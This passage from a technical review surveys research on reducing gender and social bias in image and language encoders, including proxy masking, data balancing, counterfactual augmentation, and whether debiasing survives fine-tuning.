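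The amplification figures probably overstate the effect on the network's decisions. The attacker using the network's output had detailed scores for every label, while the attacker using the correct labels had only a yes or no for each. Scores can reveal gender even when the final yes-or-no answers don't. Balancing also helped somewhat in COCO, reducing the leakage from the network's output by seven points.

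Training the encoder against an adversary worked much better. On the full datasets, it reduced amplification from 9.9 to 4.6 points in COCO and from 20.5 to 6.6 in imSitu, and lowered F1 by only 1.2 and 2.3 points. Combining it with balancing reduced amplification further, to 2.5 and 4.6 points, but accuracy was still low, as it was with the smaller balanced datasets alone. When every person in the COCO pictures was blacked out, an attacker could still guess gender correctly 65.7% of the time, which suggests how much the outlines and surroundings reveal about gender.

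### Masking the proxies as well

In text, a developer can look for such proxies by counting words. Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, did this with the text used to fine-tune BERT. They scored how strongly each word w goes with an identity word a, such as "she" or "gay":

$$\text{nPMI}(w,a)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(w,a)}{p(w)\,p(a)}}{-\ln p(w,a)}$$

Here p(w) and p(a) are the shares of texts that contain each word, and p(w, a) is the share that contain both. A score of 0 means the words occur together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always occur together. Suppose that out of 1,000 biographies, 500 use "she", 20 use "yoga", and 18 use both. The score for "yoga" and "she" is then ln(0.018/0.01) divided by −ln 0.018, or 0.15. The method, called D-Bias, replaces the identity words and every word that scores above a chosen threshold with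 a blank marker.

The table shows the results for predicting occupations from biographies.

| Words masked | Accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 0.145 |
| Identity words | 85.9% | 0.103 |
| A random 30% of words | 85.4% | 0.110 |
| Identity words and proxies | 84.4% | 0.088 |

Masking proxies as well as identity words narrowed the gap by 39%. Random masking narrowed it by 24%, so some of the benefit may have nothing to do with gender. Panda and colleagues report that masking left a smaller gap than INLP or R-LACE did, but they took the figures for those methods from the 2022 study of R-LACE, where the unedited model started with a smaller gap. INLP narrowed that gap by 8%, so masking still did better, though it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points.

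Masking proxies made more difference when BERT was fine-tuned to detect abusive comments on Wikipedia. The word "gay" appeared in 0.5% of all comments but 3% of the abusive ones, and the model flagged almost every harmless test sentence that contained it. Masking only the identity words didn't help. D-Bias reduced the average rate of false alarms across 50 identity words from 7.3% to 1.8% on artificial sentences. On real comments, the rate fell from 3.6% to 1.7%, but average accuracy for these groups fell from 90.7% to 89.8%, which suggests that the model missed more abusive comments.

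D-Bias can't find proxies that replace an identity word instead of appearing near it, or phrases whose individual words look neutral. It can also mask useful words, such as "software", which occurs more often in men's biographies but helps identify a programmer.

### Balancing billions of pictures

Discarding most of a dataset is less necessary when it contains billions of examples. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, developed a method called M4 that gives each image-text pair a probability q of staying in the training set. The probabilities must approximately satisfy two conditions:

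$$\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]=0$$

Here, s is 1 if the pair shows or mentions a man and 0 if it shows or mentions a woman, π is the desired share of men, and y is 1 if the pair involves a given occupation. The first condition corrects unequal numbers of men and women, and the second corrects differences in the contexts in which they appear.

Suppose the data contains pictures of 40 male pilots, 40 other men, 10 female pilots and 30 other women, and π is one half. Keeping all the women, a quarter of the male pilots and three-quarters of the other men leaves 40 men and 40 women, with 10 pilots in each group. This removes a third of the pictures in the example, but M4 dropped only about 10% of the training data.

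Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested M4 by training more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-text pairs. Balancing the data made the models less likely to label a random picture "man" rather than "woman", and weakened the association between gender and occupations. They also tried to separate gender from proxies such as "computer" and "briefcase". Even with balanced pictures of pilots, they reasoned, a model could associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machines and other pictures link machines with men. Including the proxies further reduced the bias toward labeling random pictures "man", but left a stronger association between gender and occupations than balancing without them, probably because M4 could not satisfy all the conditions at once.

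Balancing the training data did not significantly affect how well the models recognised gender. That helps a developer who wants searches for "mother" and "father" to work, but a developer who wants to hide gender would still need to erase it from the embeddings.

Balancing removed many pictures of people, which improved object recognition but made caption retrieval worse. In a later test with better-matched captions and a newer training method called SigLIP, both tasks improved slightly. For the most biased occupation, the model had to choose whether a man or a woman had that job, given a picture of each one's face. The gap between how often it chose each gender fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points, so it still favoured one gender about 65% to 35%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues concluded that balancing helps but is not enough by itself.

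*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a released Google model trained with the same filters. The original SigLIP matched about 85% of random pictures to "men" rather than "women", while SigLIP 2 was 7.3 points away from an even split. Google also changed the training data and added training objectives, so the filters may not account for all of the improvement. Differences in accuracy on household objects across income levels and regions shrank very slightly or not at all. M4 balances the attributes a developer chooses and can leave other differences unchanged.

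Adding more data without balancing it did not have the same effect. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion different image-text pairs. At every data scale and model size, the models chose "male" for 83% to 88% of random pictures. The association between gender and occupation didn't weaken either.

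They also found that keeping only the 5 billion English image-caption pairs that matched best improved results on standard Western benchmarks but worsened cultural diversity and fairness. Raising the share of seven rare languages in the data from 0.8% to 7% improved retrieval in those languages but slightly worsened it in common ones.

### Changing the person and keeping the picture

Counterfactual augmentation adds examples instead of removing them. In text, a program copies sentences and swaps pairs of words such as "he" and "she". Suppose 90 sentences about nurses say "she" and 10 say "he". Two-sided augmentation adds the swapped copies to the originals, which gives 100 of each. One-sided augmentation continues training on only the swapped copies, 90 of which say "he". It has a stronger effect but can overcorrect.

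Swapping has an advantage over balancing labels because it leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. If "she" appears near "children" more often than "he" does, two-sided augmentation corrects the imbalance even if nobody has identified "children" as a proxy for gender. But it doesn't remove associations between proxies, so "receptionist" and "softball" will still appear together. A woman's name that isn't on the list of pairs will also still indicate her gender.

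Pictures have no gendered words to swap, so Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023), in *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*, had a model caption each picture in ImageNet and swapped the gendered words in the caption. A second model located the person, and Stable Diffusion redrew that part of the picture to match the new caption. This produced 159,393 edited pictures, about one for every eight originals.

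They tested the pictures on three vision transformers, image encoders that divide a picture into patches and process the patches much as a language model processes words. The table shows the iEAT effect size d for associating men with careers and women with families, and accuracy on CIFAR-10, a test of recognising ten kinds of object.

| Model and training | Gender bias | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
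| BEiT, one extra pass through edited pictures | 0.65 → 0.45 | 87.5% → 84.8% |
| MoCo, one extra pass | 1.41 → 1.39 | 95.1% → 95.1% |
| MAE, one extra pass | 0.59 → 0.64 | 89.6% → 89.6% |
| MoCo, from scratch on both sets | 1.25 → 1.04 | 90.4% → 90.9% |
| MAE, from scratch on both sets | 0.50 → 0.55 | 82.9% → 71.2% |

Bias fell clearly in only two of the five runs, and at least two-thirds of it remained in both. Bias rose slightly in both MAE runs, and MAE lost almost 12 points of accuracy when trained from scratch. Brinkmann and colleagues concluded that augmentation can reduce bias but that its effect depends on the model. They did not report how much the scores vary between training runs, so the smallest changes may be noise.

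The edited pictures may also have introduced new bias. Stable Diffusion redraws the person's clothes and posture as well as the face, and it has gender associations of its own. If it gives women more feminine clothes in every setting, the encoder will learn to associate women with those clothes, even though the workplaces are balanced by gender.

### Different biases from the same pictures

If data were the only cause of bias, encoders trained on the same pictures would have similar biases. Brinkmann and colleagues ran all 15 of Steed and Caliskan's tests on six vision transformers. DINO, MoCo and MSN use discriminative training, which compares altered copies of pictures, as SimCLR does. BEiT, iGPT and MAE use generative training, which teaches a model to predict missing parts of a picture. The table gives d for eight of the tests, and the last row gives the average absolute value of d across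 all 15, calculated from the published results.

| Association tested | DINO | MoCo | MSN | BEiT | iGPT | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men career, women family | 0.38 | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Other people pleasant, Arab-Muslims unpleasant | 1.20 | 1.02 | 1.24 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Thin people pleasant, fat people unpleasant | 1.24 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 1.72 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Light skin pleasant, dark skin unpleasant | −0.13 | −0.11 | −1.09 | 1.14 | 1.31 | 0.96 |
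| European Americans pleasant, Native Americans unpleasant | 0.84 | −0.66 | 0.60 | 0.28 | −1.32 | −1.15 |
| European Americans pleasant, African Americans unpleasant | 0.49 | 1.10 | −0.78 | 1.28 | 0.54 | −0.81 |
| White people tools, Black people weapons | −0.88 | 0.77 | 0.18 | −1.58 | −1.11 | −1.30 |
| Flowers pleasant, insects unpleasant | −0.12 | 1.68 | 0.10 | −1.02 | −0.55 | −1.15 |
| Average size, all 15 tests | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

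All six models associated women with families and Arab-Muslims with unpleasantness, which suggests that these biases come from the data. Other biases reversed between models. For example, DINO and MAE had opposite biases about Native Americans, with scores of 0.84 and −1.15. Brinkmann and colleagues give MAE and MoCo as the example in their text, but both models' scores are negative in their table. MoCo was also trained on a smaller version of ImageNet than the other five models.

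The discriminative models had fewer significant biases on average. But only MoCo clearly passed the harmless flower-and-insect check, and BEiT and MAE failed it badly. This casts doubt on what the pleasantness tests measure in models other than MoCo. The skin-tone scores were high in all three generative models and negative in the others. Brightness could explain part of this difference, because a model that fills in missing parts of a picture needs to record the picture's brightness.

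Brinkmann and colleagues also found that larger models had weaker biases. The average size of iGPT's scores fell from 0.78 in the smallest version to 0.64 and then 0.53, but its association of men with careers rose from 0.22 to 0.44. MAE's average rose from 0.74 to 0.76 and then fell to 0.63, with most of that drop coming from the weight test. Higher picture resolution lowered BEiT's average from 0.82 to 0.69, while patch size had no consistent effect.

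Newer evidence gives little reason to rely on larger models to reduce bias. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested whether 194 image-text models recognised blond hair equally well in men and women. It recorded each model's accuracy for the group that model classified least accurately, usually blond men. In 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger model was on average 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet but 0.6 points less accurate for this worst group.

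The amount of training data was a better predictor than the number of parameters (correlations of 0.57 and 0.48). The difference was much larger (0.41 and 0.05) on a test where both the background and a nearby object gave misleading clues about a car's type. On that test, models trained on one filtered dataset averaged 78.7% for the worst-served group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the averages come from different sets of models. The filter also selected well-matched captions and did not balance social groups, and results on cars are a poor guide to how such filtering affects people.

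## Does a debiased model stay debiased after fine-tuning?

A debiased model often does not stay debiased, especially if the new training data contain the same bias. Fine-tuning usually changes the encoder's weights, so an earlier correction can disappear or have no effect. In one experiment, large edits to a language model's gender bias made almost no difference to the classifier later trained from it. In other experiments, corrections partly survived, and some prejudices remained after fine-tuning even when the new data did not support them.

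These experiments test the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that stereotypes a model learns in pre-training carry over into the systems developers build on it. If this is true, one biased model could harm people through thousands of systems, and debiasing it once could prevent that harm.

### Altering RoBERTa before fine-tuning

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested the hypothesis on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. They fine-tuned it for two tasks. One was to predict which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography with the pronouns removed. The other was to flag toxic comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They measured bias before and after fine-tuning:

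| Task | Upstream bias (before fine-tuning) | Downstream disparity (after fine-tuning) |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | How strongly RoBERTa links an occupation with "she" rather than "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse" | True-positive rate for she/her biographies divided by the rate for he/him biographies |
| Toxic comments | How negatively RoBERTa completes sentences such as "gay people are…" | False alarms on harmless comments that mention an identity term, relative to the overall rate |

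Before fine-tuning RoBERTa, they applied SentenceDebias, which subtracts the gender component from an embedding, at various strengths. They also added random noise to the word embeddings, or replaced all the pre-trained weights with random ones. The table shows how closely the disparities after each change correlated with those of the unaltered model. The unaltered model was 86.3% accurate on occupations and 94.3% on toxic comments.

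| Change before fine-tuning | Occupations: correlation | Occupations: accuracy | Toxic comments: correlation | Toxic comments: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentenceDebias, 50 times normal strength | 0.96 | – | – | – |
| Uniform noise | 0.67 | 82.1% | 0.91 | 93.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 78.6% | 0.78 | 80.4% |
| No pre-training | 0.93 | 80.4% | 0.64 | 67.4% |

SentenceDebias reduced bias in the pre-trained model, but the classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often from he/him biographies as from she/her ones. In the toxicity task, adding noise or skipping pre-training modestly lowered the median bias, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not fall.

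The correlation of 0.96 is weaker evidence than it looks, because it can stay high even if the gaps shrink, as long as the same occupations still have the largest ones. At that strength, the edit also enlarges the gender component instead of removing it. By the published formula, a component of 0.1 becomes 0.1 − 50 × 0.1 = −4.9, which makes gender more visible to a network that can learn to use it. But Steed and colleagues also plotted the size of the gaps at lower strengths, including the normal one, and found little change.

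The network without pre-training is more informative because it developed nearly the same pattern of disparities from the biographies alone, without any web text.

### What the fine-tuning data explain

In the unaltered model, upstream bias and downstream disparity did correlate, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxic comments. This could happen without one causing the other, because the same stereotypes appear in both the pre-training and the fine-tuning data. An invented example shows how:

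| Job | Share of women in fine-tuning data | Upstream score | Downstream ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 90% | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| C | 20% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| D | 20% | −0.6 | 0.9 |

Across all four jobs, a higher upstream score goes with a higher ratio. But jobs with the same share of women have the same ratio, whatever their upstream score.

A regression makes this comparison for real data. With u as an occupation's upstream score and π as the share of its biographies that use she/her, Steed and colleagues estimated:

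$$\ln\frac{\text{TPR}_{\text{she}}}{\text{TPR}_{\text{he}}}=\beta_0+\beta_1u+\beta_2\pi+\text{controls}$$

If pre-training determined the disparity, β₁ should be large and positive. For the unaltered model, the upstream score alone explained only 3% of the variation, and β₁ was 0.043. Adding the share of women raised the explained variation to 50% and made β₁ slightly negative (−0.068). Across all the pre-trained versions, an increase of ten percentage points in the share of she/her biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio. Reducing the upstream score by 0.3, as mitigation did for nurses, was associated with an increase of only 0.5%.

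The toxicity results fit this explanation less well. Steed and colleagues emphasised that the proportion of toxic mentions of an identity term in the fine-tuning data had a larger effect than upstream bias. But controlling for that proportion hardly changed the coefficient for upstream bias, which went from 0.57 to 0.59, so the fine-tuning data did not account for the link between upstream and downstream bias. With a different measure of upstream bias, the coefficient fell from 0.40 to 0.29 and was no longer statistically significant, so the evidence is mixed.

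### Balancing and scrubbing the new data

To test whether the share of women in the fine-tuning data caused the disparities, Steed and colleagues discarded biographies until each occupation had as many she/her as he/him biographies. The disparities still correlated at 0.94 with the original ones. They pointed out that resampling changes how often each group appears but not the context in which words appear. For example, the nurses' biographies that remain can still mention motherhood.

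For toxicity, Steed and colleagues removed all comments that mentioned an identity term from the training data. Pre-trained RoBERTa kept almost the same pattern of false alarms (a correlation of 0.93). It flagged the word "gay" on its own as toxic, which they suggested it had learned from insults on the web. Without pre-training, the pattern disappeared (a correlation of 0.09), although the network was also a much worse classifier. When the data included even a few comments with identity terms, this network developed the same biases as RoBERTa.

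The study therefore gives evidence both for and against the bias transfer hypothesis. RoBERTa's prejudice about identity terms persisted without any examples in the new data, but the occupation data alone created a disparity in a network with no earlier bias.

*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) repeated much of the study with BERT. Balancing the biographies again failed, but deleting the 75 words whose embeddings were closest to pronouns such as "he" and "she" reduced the disparity for every occupation. This agrees with Panda and colleagues' finding that masking proxies helps more than masking identity words alone. But removing identity terms from the toxicity data again helped only when the model had not been pre-trained, so the results don't fully support the paper's title.

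### When an upstream correction carries over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion, also with RoBERTa. Instead of editing its embeddings, they trained it in two stages:

1. Fine-tune the model on one task with an extra objective that reduces bias.
2. Discard the final classification layer, add a new one, and fine-tune the whole model on other data with no bias objective.

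For hate speech, the extra objective penalised the model for relying on words such as "Muslim":

$$L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\sum_{w}\phi(w,x)^2$$

Here φ(w, x) is how much the prediction for text x changes when the identity word w is removed, and α sets the weight of the penalty. For occupations, the encoder was trained against an adversary that was itself trained to predict gender.

The table compares the final models, and lower figures are better. For hate speech, the figure is the sum of the absolute differences between each identity group's false-positive rate and the overall rate. For occupations, it is the average gap in true-positive rate, and for coreference, it is the gap between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences. The hate-speech data came from the websites Gab and Stormfront.

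| First task → final task | No first stage | First stage without mitigation | First stage with mitigation | Mitigation on final task only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab → other Gab posts | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront → Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab → Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Occupations → other biographies | 13.8 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| Occupations → coreference | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | – |

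Every result was better with mitigation in the first stage than without it, but much of the total benefit came from the extra training. For occupations, the gap fell by 1.8 points, of which 1.2 came from training on more biographies without any mitigation. The remaining 0.6 is about as large as the variation between runs. In the coreference test, the first stage increased bias, and mitigation only made the increase smaller.

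Reducing bias directly on the final task usually worked much better than reducing it before fine-tuning. Abusive tweet detection was an exception: mitigation before fine-tuning raised accuracy on harmless tweets in African American English from 78.8% to 81.2%, while the same method applied directly lowered it to 77.5%.

To find out why a correction could last, Jin and colleagues tracked how much the hate-speech model relied on identity words during the second stage. This reliance started low and stayed low. Its gradient was also small, meaning that a small change in the weights would alter it little. The first stage had moved the weights to a point where further training had little tendency to restore the earlier reliance.

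The two studies differ mainly in what they changed. SentenceDebias removes a gender direction from embeddings but does not train the model to make decisions without gender. Jin and colleagues' first stage trained the model to classify text while relying less on identity words, and the second stage often involved a similar decision. Their correction was a form of fine-tuning, and Steed and colleagues considered the results compatible with their own. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a survey, cites Jin and colleagues' study for the claim that upstream mitigation is known to reduce bias transfer. The claim holds for some of the study's tests, but it is too general to guide developers.

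### Do embedding scores predict disparity?

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared WEAT scores with downstream disparity, and their results give developers little reason to check the embeddings once instead of testing every finished system. They kept the word vectors fixed while training each system, so fine-tuning could not have erased a correction to the vectors.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues varied the bias either by removing some stereotypical or counter-stereotypical sentences from the text before training the vectors, or by moving pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart after training. They avoided projection because they expected it to change WEAT scores without changing the final system, and because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it leaves words with the same neighbours.

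The clearest positive correlation was in coreference resolution with word2vec, where both tests use common career words. FastText, which builds a word's vector partly from fragments it shares with other words, showed no significant correlation on the same task. In English hate speech detection, lower WEAT scores went with smaller gaps in recall (the share of hateful tweets the system caught) when the researchers edited the finished vectors, but with larger gaps when they changed the text, so the combined results showed no trend.

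When Katô and Miyao matched the words in the two tests, only coreference showed a clear correlation. Even there, they warned against using WEAT in place of a test of the system, since WEAT might underestimate the bias. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows a similar problem with an embedding measure that correlated strongly with downstream disparity when researchers computed both on the same dataset. When they computed the embedding measure on a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation.

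### Small changes to image data

Image encoders can also pass on bias, but modest changes to the fine-tuning data have sometimes corrected it. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) built a deliberately biased encoder by training it to classify celebrity photographs by gender. They compared it with encoders trained to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. After fine-tuning each encoder on 1,024 photographs to recognise one of 11 other attributes, they measured the difference in false alarms between men and women. The gender-trained encoder produced a larger gap than the others did for four attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

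Bias was more likely to carry over when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender or harder to see than gender. Whether it carried over also depended on the amount of new data. The biased encoder's gap matched the comparison encoder's after about 512 photographs for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

Wang and Russakovsky then changed the fine-tuning data for widely used encoders. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags, and a fine-tuned version of MoCo gave far more false alarms for men. Raising the share of women in the fine-tuning photographs, while leaving the test photographs unchanged, had the following effect:

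| Women among people with eye bags | False-alarm gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46 points | 0.88 |
| 30% | 27 points | 0.88 |
| 40% | 5 points | 0.85 |

These figures are for a developer who can collect new photographs. Giving more weight to existing photographs of women with eye bags also worked, but less well. Reweighting from 20% to 40% narrowed the gap from 45 to 17 points.

The same approach helped with objects that look different in richer and poorer countries. An encoder pre-trained on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from richer regions, recognised 8.4% of household objects in a more varied collection when a tenth of its 128 fine-tuning pictures came from that collection. Raising this share to a fifth, about 13 more pictures, increased accuracy to 21.7%. An encoder pre-trained on varied pictures, but fine-tuned with the share still at a tenth, reached only 13.1%.

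Changing the data worked here, while resampling biographies did not, because it addressed the problem more directly. Wang and Russakovsky created a correlation between gender and a single visible attribute, then weakened that same correlation. A biography contains many words that indicate gender, and each can help predict an occupation even when the numbers of men and women are equal. Resampling also failed to reduce bias amplification in Wang, Zhao and colleagues' photographs, where the network predicted many labels at once, so the difference between pictures and text doesn't fully explain the results.

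The two studies also measured success differently. Wang and Russakovsky reported the size of the gap, while Steed and colleagues emphasised whether its pattern across occupations stayed the same. A pre-trained encoder also has more influence when a developer fine-tunes it on only 1,024 photographs than on several hundred thousand biographies.

### Does CLIP pass on its bias?

Two studies from 2025 seem to give opposite answers about CLIP. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* examines two CLIP models and the related model BLIP-2, all without fine-tuning. In one experiment, the researchers measured how much closer each photograph of, say, a Black woman was to 25 positive words than to 25 negative ones. They then retrieved the 500 sentences that best matched the photograph and averaged how pleasant their key words were. Across 114 such analyses, the embedding and retrieval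 measures had an average correlation of 0.83.

This design makes a high correlation likely but doesn't guarantee it, because both measures use the same similarities between pictures and text. In one test of BLIP-2, the correlation was 0.86 for phrases about White women but 0.51 for phrases about Asian men. The result shows that biased embeddings affect search when the ranking is based directly on them.

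Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias, and connected each to the same language model to answer questions about pictures and write captions. They trained only a small network that translated CLIP's embeddings into a form the language model could use. They calculated 28 correlations between bias in CLIP and bias in the finished system, using different measures and protected attributes. None was significant, and the strongest was 0.61.

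This is weak evidence that bias does not carry over, because a correlation across only ten models needs to be about 0.65 to be significant. Ramos and colleagues also found that a model's bias varied with the pictures. The model that ranked fourth-lowest overall for gender bias had the highest gender bias on pictures of guitars. A single score for CLIP could therefore miss the bias that matters for a particular task.

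They attribute the missing correlation to the connected systems becoming alike. To test this, they compared how each model arranged the same pictures relative to one another. The average similarity between models rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 afterwards. This is good evidence that the systems converge, which would explain why CLIP's original bias does not predict which system is most biased. It does not show that any of them is fair, because they could have converged on a shared bias.

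### Instruction tuning and prompting

Large language models usually go through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers. It seems to change social bias less than training on a single biased task does. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports a correlation above 0.98 between gender bias in pre-trained models and in their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning partly reduced the amount of bias but left its pattern almost unchanged. The correlation persisted when the models were asked to reason step by step.

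*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found something similar for 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement. Models with the same pre-training had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Cognitive biases are not social biases, so the study is only indirect evidence for the same conclusion about gender or race.

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) tested whether debiasing weights trained for one version of a model also work in another. The researchers trained the weights for base versions of Llama and Mistral, then loaded them into the instruction-tuned versions. Bias fell sharply there too, with only a small loss in language ability. This suggests that instruction tuning had left the original bias largely in place.

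The researchers also concluded that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model would remain essentially unbiased. Their transfer test does not show this, because they loaded the correction after instruction tuning. Testing the claim would require correcting the base model first, then fine-tuning it on biased data and measuring its bias again.

### Relearned or only hidden?

Bias can reappear after fine-tuning for two reasons. The correction may have removed the bias, and the model then learned it again from the new data. Or the correction may have only hidden the bias from a test, as with the word vectors that Gonen and Goldberg examined, and the model used what remained during fine-tuning.

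Fine-tuning can undo even a perfect correction. Suppose debiasing gives "sorority" and "fraternity" the same embedding. In the fine-tuning data, 18 of the 20 biographies that mention a sorority are of nurses, compared with two of the 20 that mention a fraternity. Training can reduce errors by moving the two embeddings apart, but the classifier will then recognise female nurses more easily than male ones. If the developer keeps the embeddings fixed, the classifier can't use these words to tell women from men.

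If the bias is only hidden, keeping the embeddings fixed doesn't help, because the new classifier can use the gender information that remains in them.

Freezing the encoder also had mixed results in Jin and colleagues' experiments, reducing bias in one hate-speech test but worsening it in others. Accuracy on harmless tweets in African American English fell from 81.2% to 64.8%. The researchers suggested that a classifier with a frozen encoder is less flexible and so relies on simple, misleading clues.

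Developers can use three checks to separate the two causes:

- Train probes on the debiased embeddings before fine-tuning. If a probe can predict the protected attribute, the edit left information that fine-tuning could use.
- Fine-tune an untrained network on the same task. Any disparity that it develops must come from the new data or the training process, not from pre-training.
- Fine-tune the debiased model on data without the unwanted association. If the old disparity returns, the model probably still contained it.

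Steed and colleagues' experiments cover parts of this list. Their experiment with an untrained network shows that the biographies alone can teach a model the occupational disparities. Their toxicity experiment shows that RoBERTa's bias about identity terms can persist even when the new data do not support it, but they had not debiased that model first. They also did not combine SentenceDebias with scrubbed data, so they could not tell how much of the occupational disparity was hidden in the edited model and how much the model relearned.

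A related risk is that a model trained to ignore one clue may use another. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested three debiasing methods on language tasks and found that the methods could increase a model's reliance on hidden biases. They studied misleading patterns in datasets, not social groups, but proxies for gender could cause the same problem.

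In their conference slides, Steed and colleagues recommended reducing bias both before and during fine-tuning, and especially choosing the data carefully at both stages. Jin and colleagues tested mitigation at both stages in hate speech detection. Adding upstream mitigation to direct mitigation lowered the false-alarm figure from 4.2 to 3.4 on Gab, but raised it from 3.8 to 4.5 on Stormfront.
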